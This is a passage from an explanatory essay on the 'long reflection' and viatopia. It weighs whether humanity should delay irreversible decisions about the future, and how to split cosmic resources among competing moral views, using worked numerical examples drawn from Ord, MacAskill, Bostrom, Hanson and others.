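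He hoped that well-informed people would eventually converge on an answer. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that a single correct answer existed, and civilisation might devote some of its resources to art and flourishing and some to pure bliss. A long delay could therefore lead to the same kind of split that a decision-maker could choose today, but with better information about which views deserve a share.

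In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length, Ord recommends that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that. This order makes sense because risk accumulates each year, so a civilisation in constant danger is unlikely to survive a debate that lasts for thousands of years.

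MacAskill has since adopted a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). It is a stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Lost adventurers who don't know where they should end up can still know that they should climb to higher ground to see the terrain. Similarly, MacAskill thinks a society can prepare itself to choose well before it chooses a destination. He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at one ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

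William MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have wealth, scientific knowledge, very little catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help better arguments win out over time. The long reflection is one form it could take.

A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value, as judged by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer, is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. By this standard, even a society that has just committed everything to A could qualify, if the observer gave A a probability of 0.6 and the society was sure to carry out its plan perfectly. The definition therefore doesn't require keeping options open, and the case for doing so has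 to come from calculations like the one above. MacAskill's estimate that the future will have 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value, if humanity survives, implies that the present world is far from a viatopia.

### Weeks, lifetimes or millennia

MacAskill no longer assumes that reflection has to be long. He thinks superintelligent AI, which would far exceed the best humans in every domain, could do so much thinking that reflection might take little calendar time. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Torges writes that people in the field now seem to take seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough. Torges thinks this idea conflates two kinds of reflection, "learning" and "becoming".

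Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact. AI could speed this up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People could act on its conclusions at once if they deferred to it, but would need longer if they wanted to understand them first. Torges expects deference to become normal, because AI systems would repeatedly prove right and those who deferred quickly would have an advantage.

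Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges argues that people change their values only by going through the experience, practice and thought that lead to the change, which takes time on the scale of a human life. If an AI simulated a man's future reflection and told him that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became wiser, he would still want revenge. If it told him that he would come to value filling the universe with a particular crystalline structure, he still wouldn't care about crystals.

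The man could hand the decision to an AI, but he would first have to choose whether it should serve his present values or the values he might come to have. Different ways of simulating his reflection might also give different answers, and Torges doubts that any of them has special authority. An AI could still help by encouraging and warning him, as a teacher or a friend does.

This argument is most persuasive if there are no moral facts to discover. Torges accepts that AI could greatly speed up the discovery of any such facts, but people might find them alien or abhorrent and refuse to act on them. Suppose an AI adviser would be right 85 per cent of the time after a month, but decision-makers have only a 50 per cent chance of following its advice instead of keeping their original choice, which has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Their chance of choosing correctly rises only to 72.5 per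 cent, and the largest loss at which waiting is still worthwhile falls from 29 to 17 per cent.

Someone who already wants to do whatever she would favour after ideal reflection could reply that she only needs an accurate forecast. That works for her if she has settled what ideal reflection is, but a society whose members disagree about this would have to argue about the method before it could use the answer. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill says reflection might take thousands of years if human decision-makers insist on going through the whole process themselves, or months if they are willing to defer to AI. He and Torges seem to agree that AI could think very quickly, so much of the dispute is about whether deferring to it is good enough.

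If becoming takes a human lifetime of, say, 70 years, waiting is worthwhile in the original example only if the annual risk of losing control is below about 0.5 per cent. That is far easier to achieve than a risk of one in 29,000, but much harder than staying in control for a month.

Extra time might not improve the decision. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too flawed to handle extremely powerful technologies, because they lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time, and the attempt might fail. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. If people reasoned worse after a long delay than they do now, the chance of being right would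 fall below 0.6, and waiting would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks.

### Hanson's objection

Ord's examples of potentially irreversible steps include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt many new biological forms. A society that postponed all such steps would have to restrict much of what people do. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that this would require something that deserved the name "world government".

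Hanson points out that irreversible change is common and can happen without anyone planning it. Within a few decades, similar small choices by many people can add up to changes that society could undo only with enormous effort. Preventing every practically irreversible change for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, which means controlling a few exceptional dangers.

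The delay would also change the people living through it. Hanson expects them to get used to a static world of discussion, and expects many to come to see it as ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal, so the delay might continue forever. That would be one of the worst errors possible on a view that places great value on filling the universe with flourishing lives.

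Ord also feared a single centre of power, which he thought could lock in bad values. He guessed that existential security needed only the bare minimum of binding international constraints, enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering humanity. But that minimum wouldn't stop millions of people from altering their own biology. Hanson's objection therefore seems right if the long reflection is supposed to prevent every irreversible change. But Hanson accepts that temporary limits on a few kinds of change might be feasible.

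### Delaying only a few things

A temporary ban on permanent claims to other star systems would be one such limit. People could still change their laws, technology and ways of life. Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring anyone able to launch a settlement mission, which is a serious task but far less intrusive than supervising everything that might change society.

The drawback is that changes at home could still determine the eventual decision. If people created billions of contented digital minds during the delay, those minds might later vote on what to do with the stars. Narrower restrictions are easier to live under, but they allow more irreversible change.

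*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes starting with a very short delay. As AI progress accelerates, the leading country might pause its most advanced AI development for a month. It could plausibly do this alone without losing its lead, and it could extend the pause if it needed more time. Alternatively, once AI had reached human level and shared human aims, representatives of every country could spend a month writing a constitution that covered the allocation of space resources and the rights of AI systems. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. When deciding how long to continue, they would have much better advice than anyone has today.

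This partly answers Hanson's worry about vetoes. If a delay ends automatically unless people renew it, a small group can't keep it going by refusing to agree. But the same group might now be able to end it too soon. If each renewal of a one-month pause had a 90 per cent chance of success, the pause would have only a 28 per cent chance of surviving 12 renewals.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries, so that the world is ready when superintelligence arrives. The delay would restrain one technology for a limited time, as Hanson's concession allows, but it would take much more cooperation than a month's pause by one country.

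### Who governs in the meantime

Even a short delay gives someone power over what happens next. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), doubted that humanity could eliminate existential risks without first making irreversible political decisions. It might need a global government, or a single dominant power, that could force people to give up short-term gains, and humanity would then have made one of its most important commitments before the reflection began.

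MacAskill calls a related danger "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves for only ten years at first. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, for a total of 70 years in power. A temporary constitution could become permanent in the same way, so it matters a great deal whether the people in charge can extend their own terms. Dividing power among many groups would make such extensions harder, but it would also make it harder to agree on any delay.

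An interim government could also shape the result without trying to stay in power, because it would influence what schools taught, which AI advisers people consulted and who took part in the debate. Its preparations wouldn't be neutral between moral views either. Wealth and advanced technology are useful for almost any purpose, including terrible ones, so someone who thinks settling space would be a catastrophe may not want society to become better at it while the debate continues.

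One way to reduce the interim government's influence would be to skip the delay and divide the universe equally now. MacAskill considered this in 2018, imagining that ten billion people each received a thousand galaxies and could then trade. He thought it would probably turn out fairly well, but worried that many people might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. Equal division would also be irreversible.

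### Views that count waiting as a loss

On some utilitarian views, every delay loses an enormous amount of value. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that at least ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second that settlement of the local supercluster of galaxies is postponed. If advanced computers could simulate human minds, the figure rises to about 10<sup>29</sup>.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a delay of 10,000 years wastes only about 0.001 per cent of what is available. Someone who holds a linear view and gives future people full weight can therefore put almost all of the 29 per cent allowance towards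 the risk of losing control.

People who care mainly about preventing suffering have a different reason to doubt the value of waiting. One argument for waiting is that they lose nothing if humanity survives and reflects, because later generations could decide not to settle space if this turned out to cause too much suffering. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, objects that generations careful enough to do this are the least likely to cause vast suffering. He expects most of the suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return before compassionate people get control. If careful people had only a one in five chance of being in charge, what they learned could improve only that fifth of futures. Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because later generations will know more.

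The harm from postponement is much more immediate on a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people who already exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it. Developing it immediately then raises life expectancy if 1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40, where *x* is the chance that doing so would kill everyone, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent.

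That calculation compares immediate development with never developing superintelligence at all. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. The longest delays are worthwhile when safety improves fairly slowly but still fast enough to matter, because faster progress shortens the wait needed and people gain little by waiting if safety barely improves. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

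Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as only part of ethics. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, describes it as a possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'". Its delegates would care a great deal about getting cures soon and much less about who eventually owned distant galaxies. Delegates for future generations might accept faster medical progress in return for a ban on early claims in space. Both groups could do well if medicine and space settlement were separate decisions. But a superintelligence able to cure ageing might also enable whoever controlled it to claim the galaxies, so the deal would have to restrict how people used the technology from the day it arrived.

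## Whether splitting limits losses or guarantees a mediocre result

A civilisation that postpones its decision may still be unsure which moral view is correct when it has to act. If it then divides its resources among those views, it can't lose everything to one error, but it may also give up its chance of a near-best future. Critics see this as a guarantee of mediocrity. The objection is serious for some moral views and almost irrelevant for others, because they differ in how much value they assign to additional resources.

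### What a share is worth

If value is linear in resources on both A and B, and neither view gains from the other's share, then a share *s* of the resources achieves a fraction *s* of the possible value on that view. A mostly-great future requires more than half of the possible value, so a split future can be mostly-great on at most one of the two views. If ten such views had equal shares, the future would be mostly-great on none of them.

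On a bounded view, a small share of the resources may achieve almost all the possible value. In the earlier example, one unit out of 100 achieves 90 per cent of the maximum. If each further unit closes 90 per cent of the remaining gap, ten units are practically as good as 100. This holds only if the available resources can get close to the maximum. If all 100 units together would get only a tenth of the way there, value is almost linear in resources over the relevant range. The table gives the percentage of achievable value that different shares secure.

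| Share of resources | Linear view | Bounded view, low ceiling | Bounded view, high ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10% | Over 99.9% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 40% | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 60% | 60% | Over 99.9% | 61% |

The 50 per cent threshold can make splitting between linear views look worse or better than it is. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a sixty–forty split has a 60 per cent chance of producing a mostly-great future, the same as giving everything to A. An even split has no chance, though it is almost as good as a 51–49 split on either view. The loss in expected value, 8 units out of 60 for the sixty–forty split, is a better measure of hedging's downside. The sixty–forty split does rule out a near-best future, which Forethought defines as one with at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value.

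Splitting would be much worse if value grew faster than resources. Suppose value grew with the square of resources, and A were 60 per cent likely to be correct and B 40 per cent. A sixty–forty split would achieve 36 per cent of the possible value if A is correct and 16 per cent if B is, an average of 28 per cent. Backing only A would average 60 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it very implausible that value grows faster than resources.

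### One galaxy and 20 billion others

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a division in which each side gives up very little. People with fairly ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and total utilitarians use all the other galaxies that humanity can reach. There are about 20 billion galaxies in the "affectable universe", Ord's term in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) for the region we can causally influence. The utilitarians therefore give up about one part in 20 billion of what they could have achieved. The others give up almost nothing, because a common-sense utopia has most of the value they think possible.

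Dividing the galaxies in proportion to credence would be wasteful here. If the ordinary view had a credence of 0.4, it would receive eight billion galaxies and have almost no use for them, while total utilitarianism would lose 40 per cent of its achievable value. Both views could gain if the ordinary view traded away nearly all of its galaxies.

The division works only if people in the Milky Way don't mind what happens elsewhere, and someone who wants to leave the cosmos untouched would mind. It may also depend on when people make the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people have some desires with steeply diminishing returns and others with constant returns. If they bargained now, a modest share might give them most of what they want. Once they were very rich, they would have satisfied the first kind of desire and would be bargaining only over the second, which is much harder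 to satisfy. Waiting could therefore mean giving up more of what they want to reach a compromise.

### Getting five questions right at once

Splitting resources between two moral views can secure a respectable fraction of the possible value, but splitting them across the answers to several moral questions may not. Suppose there are five independent questions, such as what wellbeing is and how much diversity matters, each with three equally likely answers, and that resources produce value only if people use them in accordance with the right answer to all five. There are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations of answers, so an equal split between them guarantees 1/243 of the maximum, or about 0.4 per cent.

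Betting everything on one combination has the same expected value as splitting, because it has a 1 in 243 chance of producing the maximum and otherwise produces nothing. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either plan, but someone averse to moral risk should prefer the split, however small its result.

That tie disappears when some answers are more likely than others. The lower rows of the table assume that each question has one answer with credence 0.6 and two with 0.2 each.

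| Credences for each question | Strategy | Average result | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Split equally between all combinations | 0.4% | None |
| Equal | Back one combination | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Split equally between all combinations | 0.4% | None |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Split in proportion to credence | 1.6% | None |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Back the likeliest combination | 7.8% | 92.2% |

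With one question, proportional shares would achieve 44 per cent of the possible value on average, compared with 60 per cent for backing the likeliest answer. With five, they would sacrifice nearly four fifths of the expected value of backing the likeliest answers, because losses from hedging compound in the same way as losses from error.

These results assume that one wrong answer destroys all value. If each wrong answer instead halved the value, an equal split would guarantee 13 per cent of the maximum. If each wrong answer reduced it by only a tenth, the guarantee would be 71 per cent. The mediocrity objection therefore depends heavily on the multiplicative model of value.

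If a wrong answer to any one question is as damaging as the example assumes, research protects better than splitting. Settling a question before dividing the resources triples the guaranteed result. Settling two would leave 27 combinations and raise the guarantee to 3.7 per cent.

### The argument that most views are demanding

If most plausible views had low ceilings, a civilisation could give each of them a small share and satisfy nearly all of them. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that few views are like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures comes close to the best one, and "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely unless people deliberately aim for the best. They then go through the main kinds of view:

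- **Linear views.** A mostly-great future must use most of the reachable resources, and must use them in something close to the best way. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left every other galaxy empty would achieve one 20 billionth of the possible value.
- **Views with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe.** The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. A curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so these views are linear in practice.
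- **Views with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes.** If the ceiling is high, these are roughly linear too. If it is low, but the view scores good and bad things separately, even a tiny amount of bad use can ruin the future.
- **Views with a low ceiling that subtract bad things from good ones first.** These are easygoing, and a small share can satisfy them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt views of the last kind. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them would be exactly as good as extinction. On these views, adding one star system with a common-sense utopia would make that whole future mostly-great, which seems absurd. These views also value the difference humanity makes rather than how good the world is, so they can favour options that are plainly worse for the world, as donors did in the coin example. And if value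 has a low ceiling but no floor, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, making extinction look attractive.

### Where the argument is weakest

The claim that a large universe makes bounded views linear has some formal support. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study views on which the value of the world isn't the sum of the value of each life, such as average utilitarianism. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. Doubling everyone's welfare raises the average to 2, but adding any number of people with a welfare of 1.5 can't raise it above 1.5.

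But the average should also include everyone else who has ever lived. About 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates have lived on Earth, according to a rough estimate that Tarsney and Thomas call conservative. If their average welfare was zero, adding a trillion people with a welfare of 1.5 raises the overall average about 150 times as much as doubling the welfare of the original ten billion. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as this background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a view that adds up how far each life's welfare exceeds the background average.

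That agreement holds only while the new population is small compared with the old one. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10<sup>32</sup> century-long lives, 200 billion times as many as the vertebrates. Earth's past animals are therefore too few to make average utilitarianism linear when the question is how to divide the galaxies. Vast alien populations could make it linear, but nobody knows whether they exist. Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that they haven't conclusively shown that the background population is large enough.

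A huge alien population would make some bounded views nearly linear but not others, depending on how value approaches the ceiling. Let *x* be the amount of good in the universe, in units chosen so that the first unit gets halfway to the ceiling, and suppose humanity could add 10 units. On one view, value is *x*/(*x* + 1), and on another it is 1 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup>. In an otherwise empty universe, half of humanity's resources would secure 92 per cent of the value that all of them could add on the first view, and 97 per cent on the second. If aliens have already produced 1,000 units, the first figure falls to 50 per cent, as it would on a linear view, but the second is still 97 per cent. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that bounded views may be linear in practice, but their example of a bounded function, the hyperbolic tangent, behaves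 like the second view.

Someone with a bounded view could instead ignore everyone she can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that she would then be trying to improve her own part of the universe, even when this made the universe as a whole worse. They also show that people who share such a view can end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached together. In their example, two average utilitarians act in turn, and each counts only people who live after she acts. The first creates a slightly unhappy person to change what the second will choose.

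The case against easygoing views is also incomplete. In the discussion beneath *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the commenter OscarD proposes multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One extra happy star system would barely change either factor, so it couldn't change a whole future from worthless to mostly-great. MacAskill agrees that this solves the problem, but replies that the proposal must still ignore the rest of the universe to avoid becoming linear, and that it probably makes early extinction look very good on average.

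Easygoing views may be a narrow slice of the possible views and still deserve a large credence, because linear views also have consequences that are hard to accept. Intuitively, a guaranteed common-sense utopia seems better than a 10 per cent chance of the best future, and MacAskill and Assadi report that when the chance is only 0.1 per cent, no future seems good enough to justify the gamble. On a linear view that gives weight to distant galaxies, the gamble is vastly better. A decision-maker torn between these verdicts has a good reason to give the easygoing view at least the small share it needs.

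### Is the future's value all-or-nothing?

A more radical objection is that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. It would support Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. It would also make securing a 40 per cent share for a view pointless, because partial success would hardly exist.

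One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. One reply is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has a low ceiling, so most surviving civilisations will get near it. This works only if the ceiling is low enough for most futures to approach but high enough that the present world isn't already there.

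The third argument, which matters most for splitting, is that the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary ones that everything else is negligible. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by asking whether the best uses are worth, on average, over a thousand times as much per unit of resources as other uses that do some good. The evidence is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too.

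MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would prefer ten years that are always as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years seems to doubt that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But people didn't evolve to be happy, and they may be unable to imagine how good an experience could be. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

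Perhaps a decision-maker should act as if the gap between the best uses and ordinary ones were enormous, because more would be at stake if it were. One objection is that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. It would favour assuming that the best uses are 100,000 times better, and then that they are ten billion times better.

Even if each unit of resources produces either full value or none, the future as a whole can fall somewhere in between. If people who pursue the best use control 30 per cent of the galaxies and everyone else produces nothing of value, the future achieves 30 per cent of its potential. MacAskill and Assadi therefore treat the division of resources as one of their main arguments against Dichotomy.

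Partial losses can also matter more than the risk of catastrophe. In one example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the government lowers its expected value from 99 to 95, so anyone who considered only the risk of catastrophe would choose the worse option.

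### Overlapping purposes and trade

The bleakest results for splitting assume that one view's share is worthless on every other view. Let *r* be the value on your view of a unit that someone else uses for her purposes, compared with a unit put to the use you think best. With a share *s*, your view then achieves

*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)

If *r* is a thousandth, a 40 per cent share achieves only about 40 per cent. If *r* is 0.3, it achieves 58 per cent, which is mostly-great. In a sixty–forty split, the future is mostly-great on both views whenever *r* is above one sixth. With ten views holding equal shares, *r* would have to be above about 0.44 for the future to be mostly-great on all of them. Evidence about how far the best uses surpass ordinary ones is therefore also evidence about how well a hedge can do.

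Trade can help even when *r* is zero. Hybrid goods, which serve two views at once, are probably rare between linear views, but people may also value different resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that some groups might want star systems with habitable rocky planets, while others might want to preserve beautiful regions. Suppose resources are divided equally between two kinds. On view A, the first kind is worth three times as much as the second, and on view B the reverse holds. If each side receives half of each kind, both achieve 50 per cent of their maximum. If they then swap so that each holds only the kind it values more, both achieve 75 per cent.

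This gain shrinks quickly as the views' valuations converge. If each side valued its preferred kind only 10 per cent more than the other, a complete swap would raise both from 50 to just over 52 per cent. Someone who only wants to produce as much bliss as possible probably won't care much where she does it. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, if nobody carries out threats, linear views are the only ones on which compromise and trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future.

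### A small fraction of an enormous future

Defenders of splitting can also argue that the result would be extremely good by any ordinary standard, not mediocre. In the example with 243 combinations, the equal split puts about 82 million galaxies to the best possible use. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even one flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to the solar system.

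On a linear view, though, each missing galaxy matters as much as one that people use well, and nearly 20 billion are missing. A future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still not be mostly-great, as with common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that people who reached such a world would get used to it and notice how much better it could be. Absolute size is therefore a good reply to the objection that the hedge achieves little, but it doesn't justify choosing the hedge over a better plan.

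Evidence could resolve some of the disagreement. Critics of splitting should worry less if psychologists found that the best experiences of different kinds were only a few times better than ordinary good ones, or if people who began with different moral views came to favour similar uses of resources after long reflection. Defenders should worry more if the best experiences turned out to be a thousand times better, or if better moral arguments showed that one wrong answer can make everything else worthless. Discovering vast alien civilisations would also count against splitting for people whose views cap the value of the whole universe, at least if those views become linear in a crowded universe.

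Greater confidence would also weaken the case for splitting. If the leading answer to each of the five questions had a credence of 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, backing the leading answers would achieve 59 per cent of the maximum on average, while splitting in proportion to credence would achieve 36 per cent.

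## When one moral view counts another's share as a catastrophe

In the examples so far, view A counted B's share as wasted at worst. But some moral views count what others do with their resources as actively bad. Someone who thinks that settling other star systems would spread suffering won't be consoled by controlling 60 per cent of them if the other 40 per cent are full of the suffering she most wants to prevent. The harm between views is the value one moral view loses for each unit of resources another view uses. When this harm is large, dividing the resources can be worse than backing either view alone, or than leaving everything unused.

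### How large a share A needs

Let 1 be the most that either view could achieve with all the resources, and suppose A loses *c* for each unit B uses. If A gets a share *s*, the split is worth this much on view A:

*s* − *c*(1 − *s*)

This is positive only if *s* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Harm to A per unit B uses (*c*) | Share A needs for a positive result | Value of a sixty–forty split on view A |
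|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | −1.4 |
| 100 | 99% | −39.4 |

The threshold doesn't depend on comparing theories, because *c* measures view A's losses relative to view A's own gains. A decision-maker who doesn't know how to compare A with B can still work out that a split would be a disaster if A is correct.

Suppose *c* is 5 and it doesn't matter under B what happens with A's share. The decision-maker still has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

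| Allocation | Value if A is correct | Value if B is correct | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units to A, 40 to B | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.68 | −1.4 |
| 86 to A, 14 to B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All to A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All to B | −5 | 1 | −2.6 | −5 |
| Nothing used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sixty–forty split is worse than using nothing, both on average and in the worst case. Giving everything to A has the highest average and can't end below zero. Aversion to moral risk still favours giving B something, but much less than before. The worst-case rule, which gave an even split when neither view counted the other's share as harmful, now gives A about 86 units, and the logarithmic rule gives A about 93. Splitting in proportion to credence no longer matches any of these rules.

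### Objections to settling space

The environmentalist and suffering-focused views that oppose settling space can differ in how much harm they attribute to it.

An environmentalist might think that untouched star systems have value and settled ones have none. Her view is an ordinary linear view with *c* at zero, so a reserve covering 60 per cent of the cosmos achieves 60 per cent of what she wants. Another might regard settlement as desecration, which makes each settled system a wrong as well as a missed opportunity. If *c* is 5, the same reserve is worth −1.4 to her. Both consider leaving the stars alone the best possible outcome, so "nothing used" would be worth 1 on view A instead of 0.

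On a suffering-focused view, the harm depends on what the settlers do. Suppose a tenth of B's resources support lives of suffering, perhaps because B's society tolerates some misery out of respect for people's autonomy. Suppose also that, on view A, a unit of resources used this way is 50 times as bad as a unit spent on A's own projects is good. Then *c* is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and A needs 83 per cent of the resources. Halving the amount of suffering would halve *c* and reduce A's required share to 71 per cent. Changing how B uses its share may therefore protect A better than moving a few more units to A.

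### One bad part in 10<sup>22</sup>

Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to B's share. On some bounded views, a minute amount of it does most of the damage.

A bounded view might add up all the good things in the future and cap their total value, do the same separately for the bad things, and then subtract the bad from the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this more natural than subtracting before applying a cap. Suppose *x* star systems' worth of good things have a value of 1 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup>, and bad things count against the total on the same curve. A common-sense utopia around one star then gets halfway to the ceiling, while a civilisation that fills all of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach gets practically all the way.

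But if one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of that civilisation is bad, the bad parts add up to one star system, which subtracts 0.5 and leaves the future just short of mostly-great. With ten bad star systems, its value is 0.001. If bad things matter twice as much as good ones, a single bad star system cancels all the good in the universe. If the view instead subtracted bad star systems before applying the ceiling, they would have almost no effect on the future's value.

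No realistic division of resources could protect a view like this. Every other group would have to avoid creating anything the view counts as bad, and even its own supporters would probably make a mistake somewhere. But the figure of 10<sup>22</sup> depends on the ceiling being very low. If it took a million happy star systems to get halfway to the ceiling, one bad system would lower the total by less than a millionth.

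The floor is also hard to defend. Once a future contains many bad things, a view with a floor gives almost no weight to additional ones, so it could recommend adding a vast amount of suffering to gain a little happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this "seems totally wrong", and conclude that the least implausible views of this kind probably have a ceiling but no floor. Removing the floor makes hostile uses matter even more, because they can then subtract value without limit.

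### When the hostility is mutual

Now suppose that A and B each lose 5 for every unit the other uses. An even split is worth 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = −2 on both views. If the decision-maker bets everything on one view, she gets 1 if it is correct and −5 if it isn't. The split limits the loss to 2, but using nothing is better still, because it is worth 0 on both views. Betting everything on A averages −1.4, which is also worse than using nothing. It would be better only if her credence in A were above five sixths.

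A split can be absurd when the options interfere with each other. In the flooded-mine example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, if the decision-maker divides her bricks between the two shafts, the water washes the bricks into the shafts and the debris kills every animal, which both of her moral views rank as the worst outcome.

Imagined representatives of the views may fail to avoid such results even if they know each other's plans. When Jane was torn between funding more births and funding fewer, each representative did better by funding its own programme, whatever the other did, so their efforts cancelled out. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does the best it can but together they do worse than they could have.

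In Lloyd's numerical example, two theories have equal credence and each controls 50 units. A unit spent on a theory's favourite project is worth 10 on that theory and −10 on the other, so if both fund their favourites, the result is worth 500 − 500 = 0 on each. A third project is worth 9 per unit on both, so a contract to put all 100 units into it raises the result to 900 on each. If each favourite did five times as much harm on the other theory, the contract would still yield 900, but the result without it would be −2,000. A deal therefore improves the result more when theories are hostile than when they merely differ, provided some project is good on both.

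### Finding a compromise

People whose moral views seem directly opposed may still be able to make a deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent the suffering in them even if most wild habitats disappear. In this scenario, whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence will control the future. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so each has an expected value of 50.

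The ecologists may care more about keeping every species, and especially large, majestic animals, than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They could also keep some of every species and offer lifelike robots or simulations in place of other wildlife. Tomasik guesses that each side might value this compromise at about 60, which it would get for certain.

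Both sides can gain from a compromise because they differ in which animals matter most to them, a detail that the labels "preserve" and "eliminate" leave out. If the ecologists valued every insect as much as every elephant, and the welfarists cared equally about preventing each animal's suffering, each concession would set one side back by exactly as much as it helped the other. They could still agree to divide the animals evenly, but neither side would expect a better result than it would get by fighting.

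The terms of a compromise also depend on power. In another version, the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance of winning. Tomasik uses the Nash solution and an illustrative curve of possible deals to find a compromise worth about 34 to them and 88 to the ecologists. Both do better than the 20 and 80 they could expect from fighting, but the ecologists get most of what they want because they are stronger, whether or not their view is more likely to be correct. A morally uncertain decision-maker could replace each side's chance of winning with her credence in its view, but a society of rival groups could not. Tomasik has strong reservations about colonising space, but is willing to let others pursue it in the hope that they will accept safeguards against suffering.

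### Banning the worst uses

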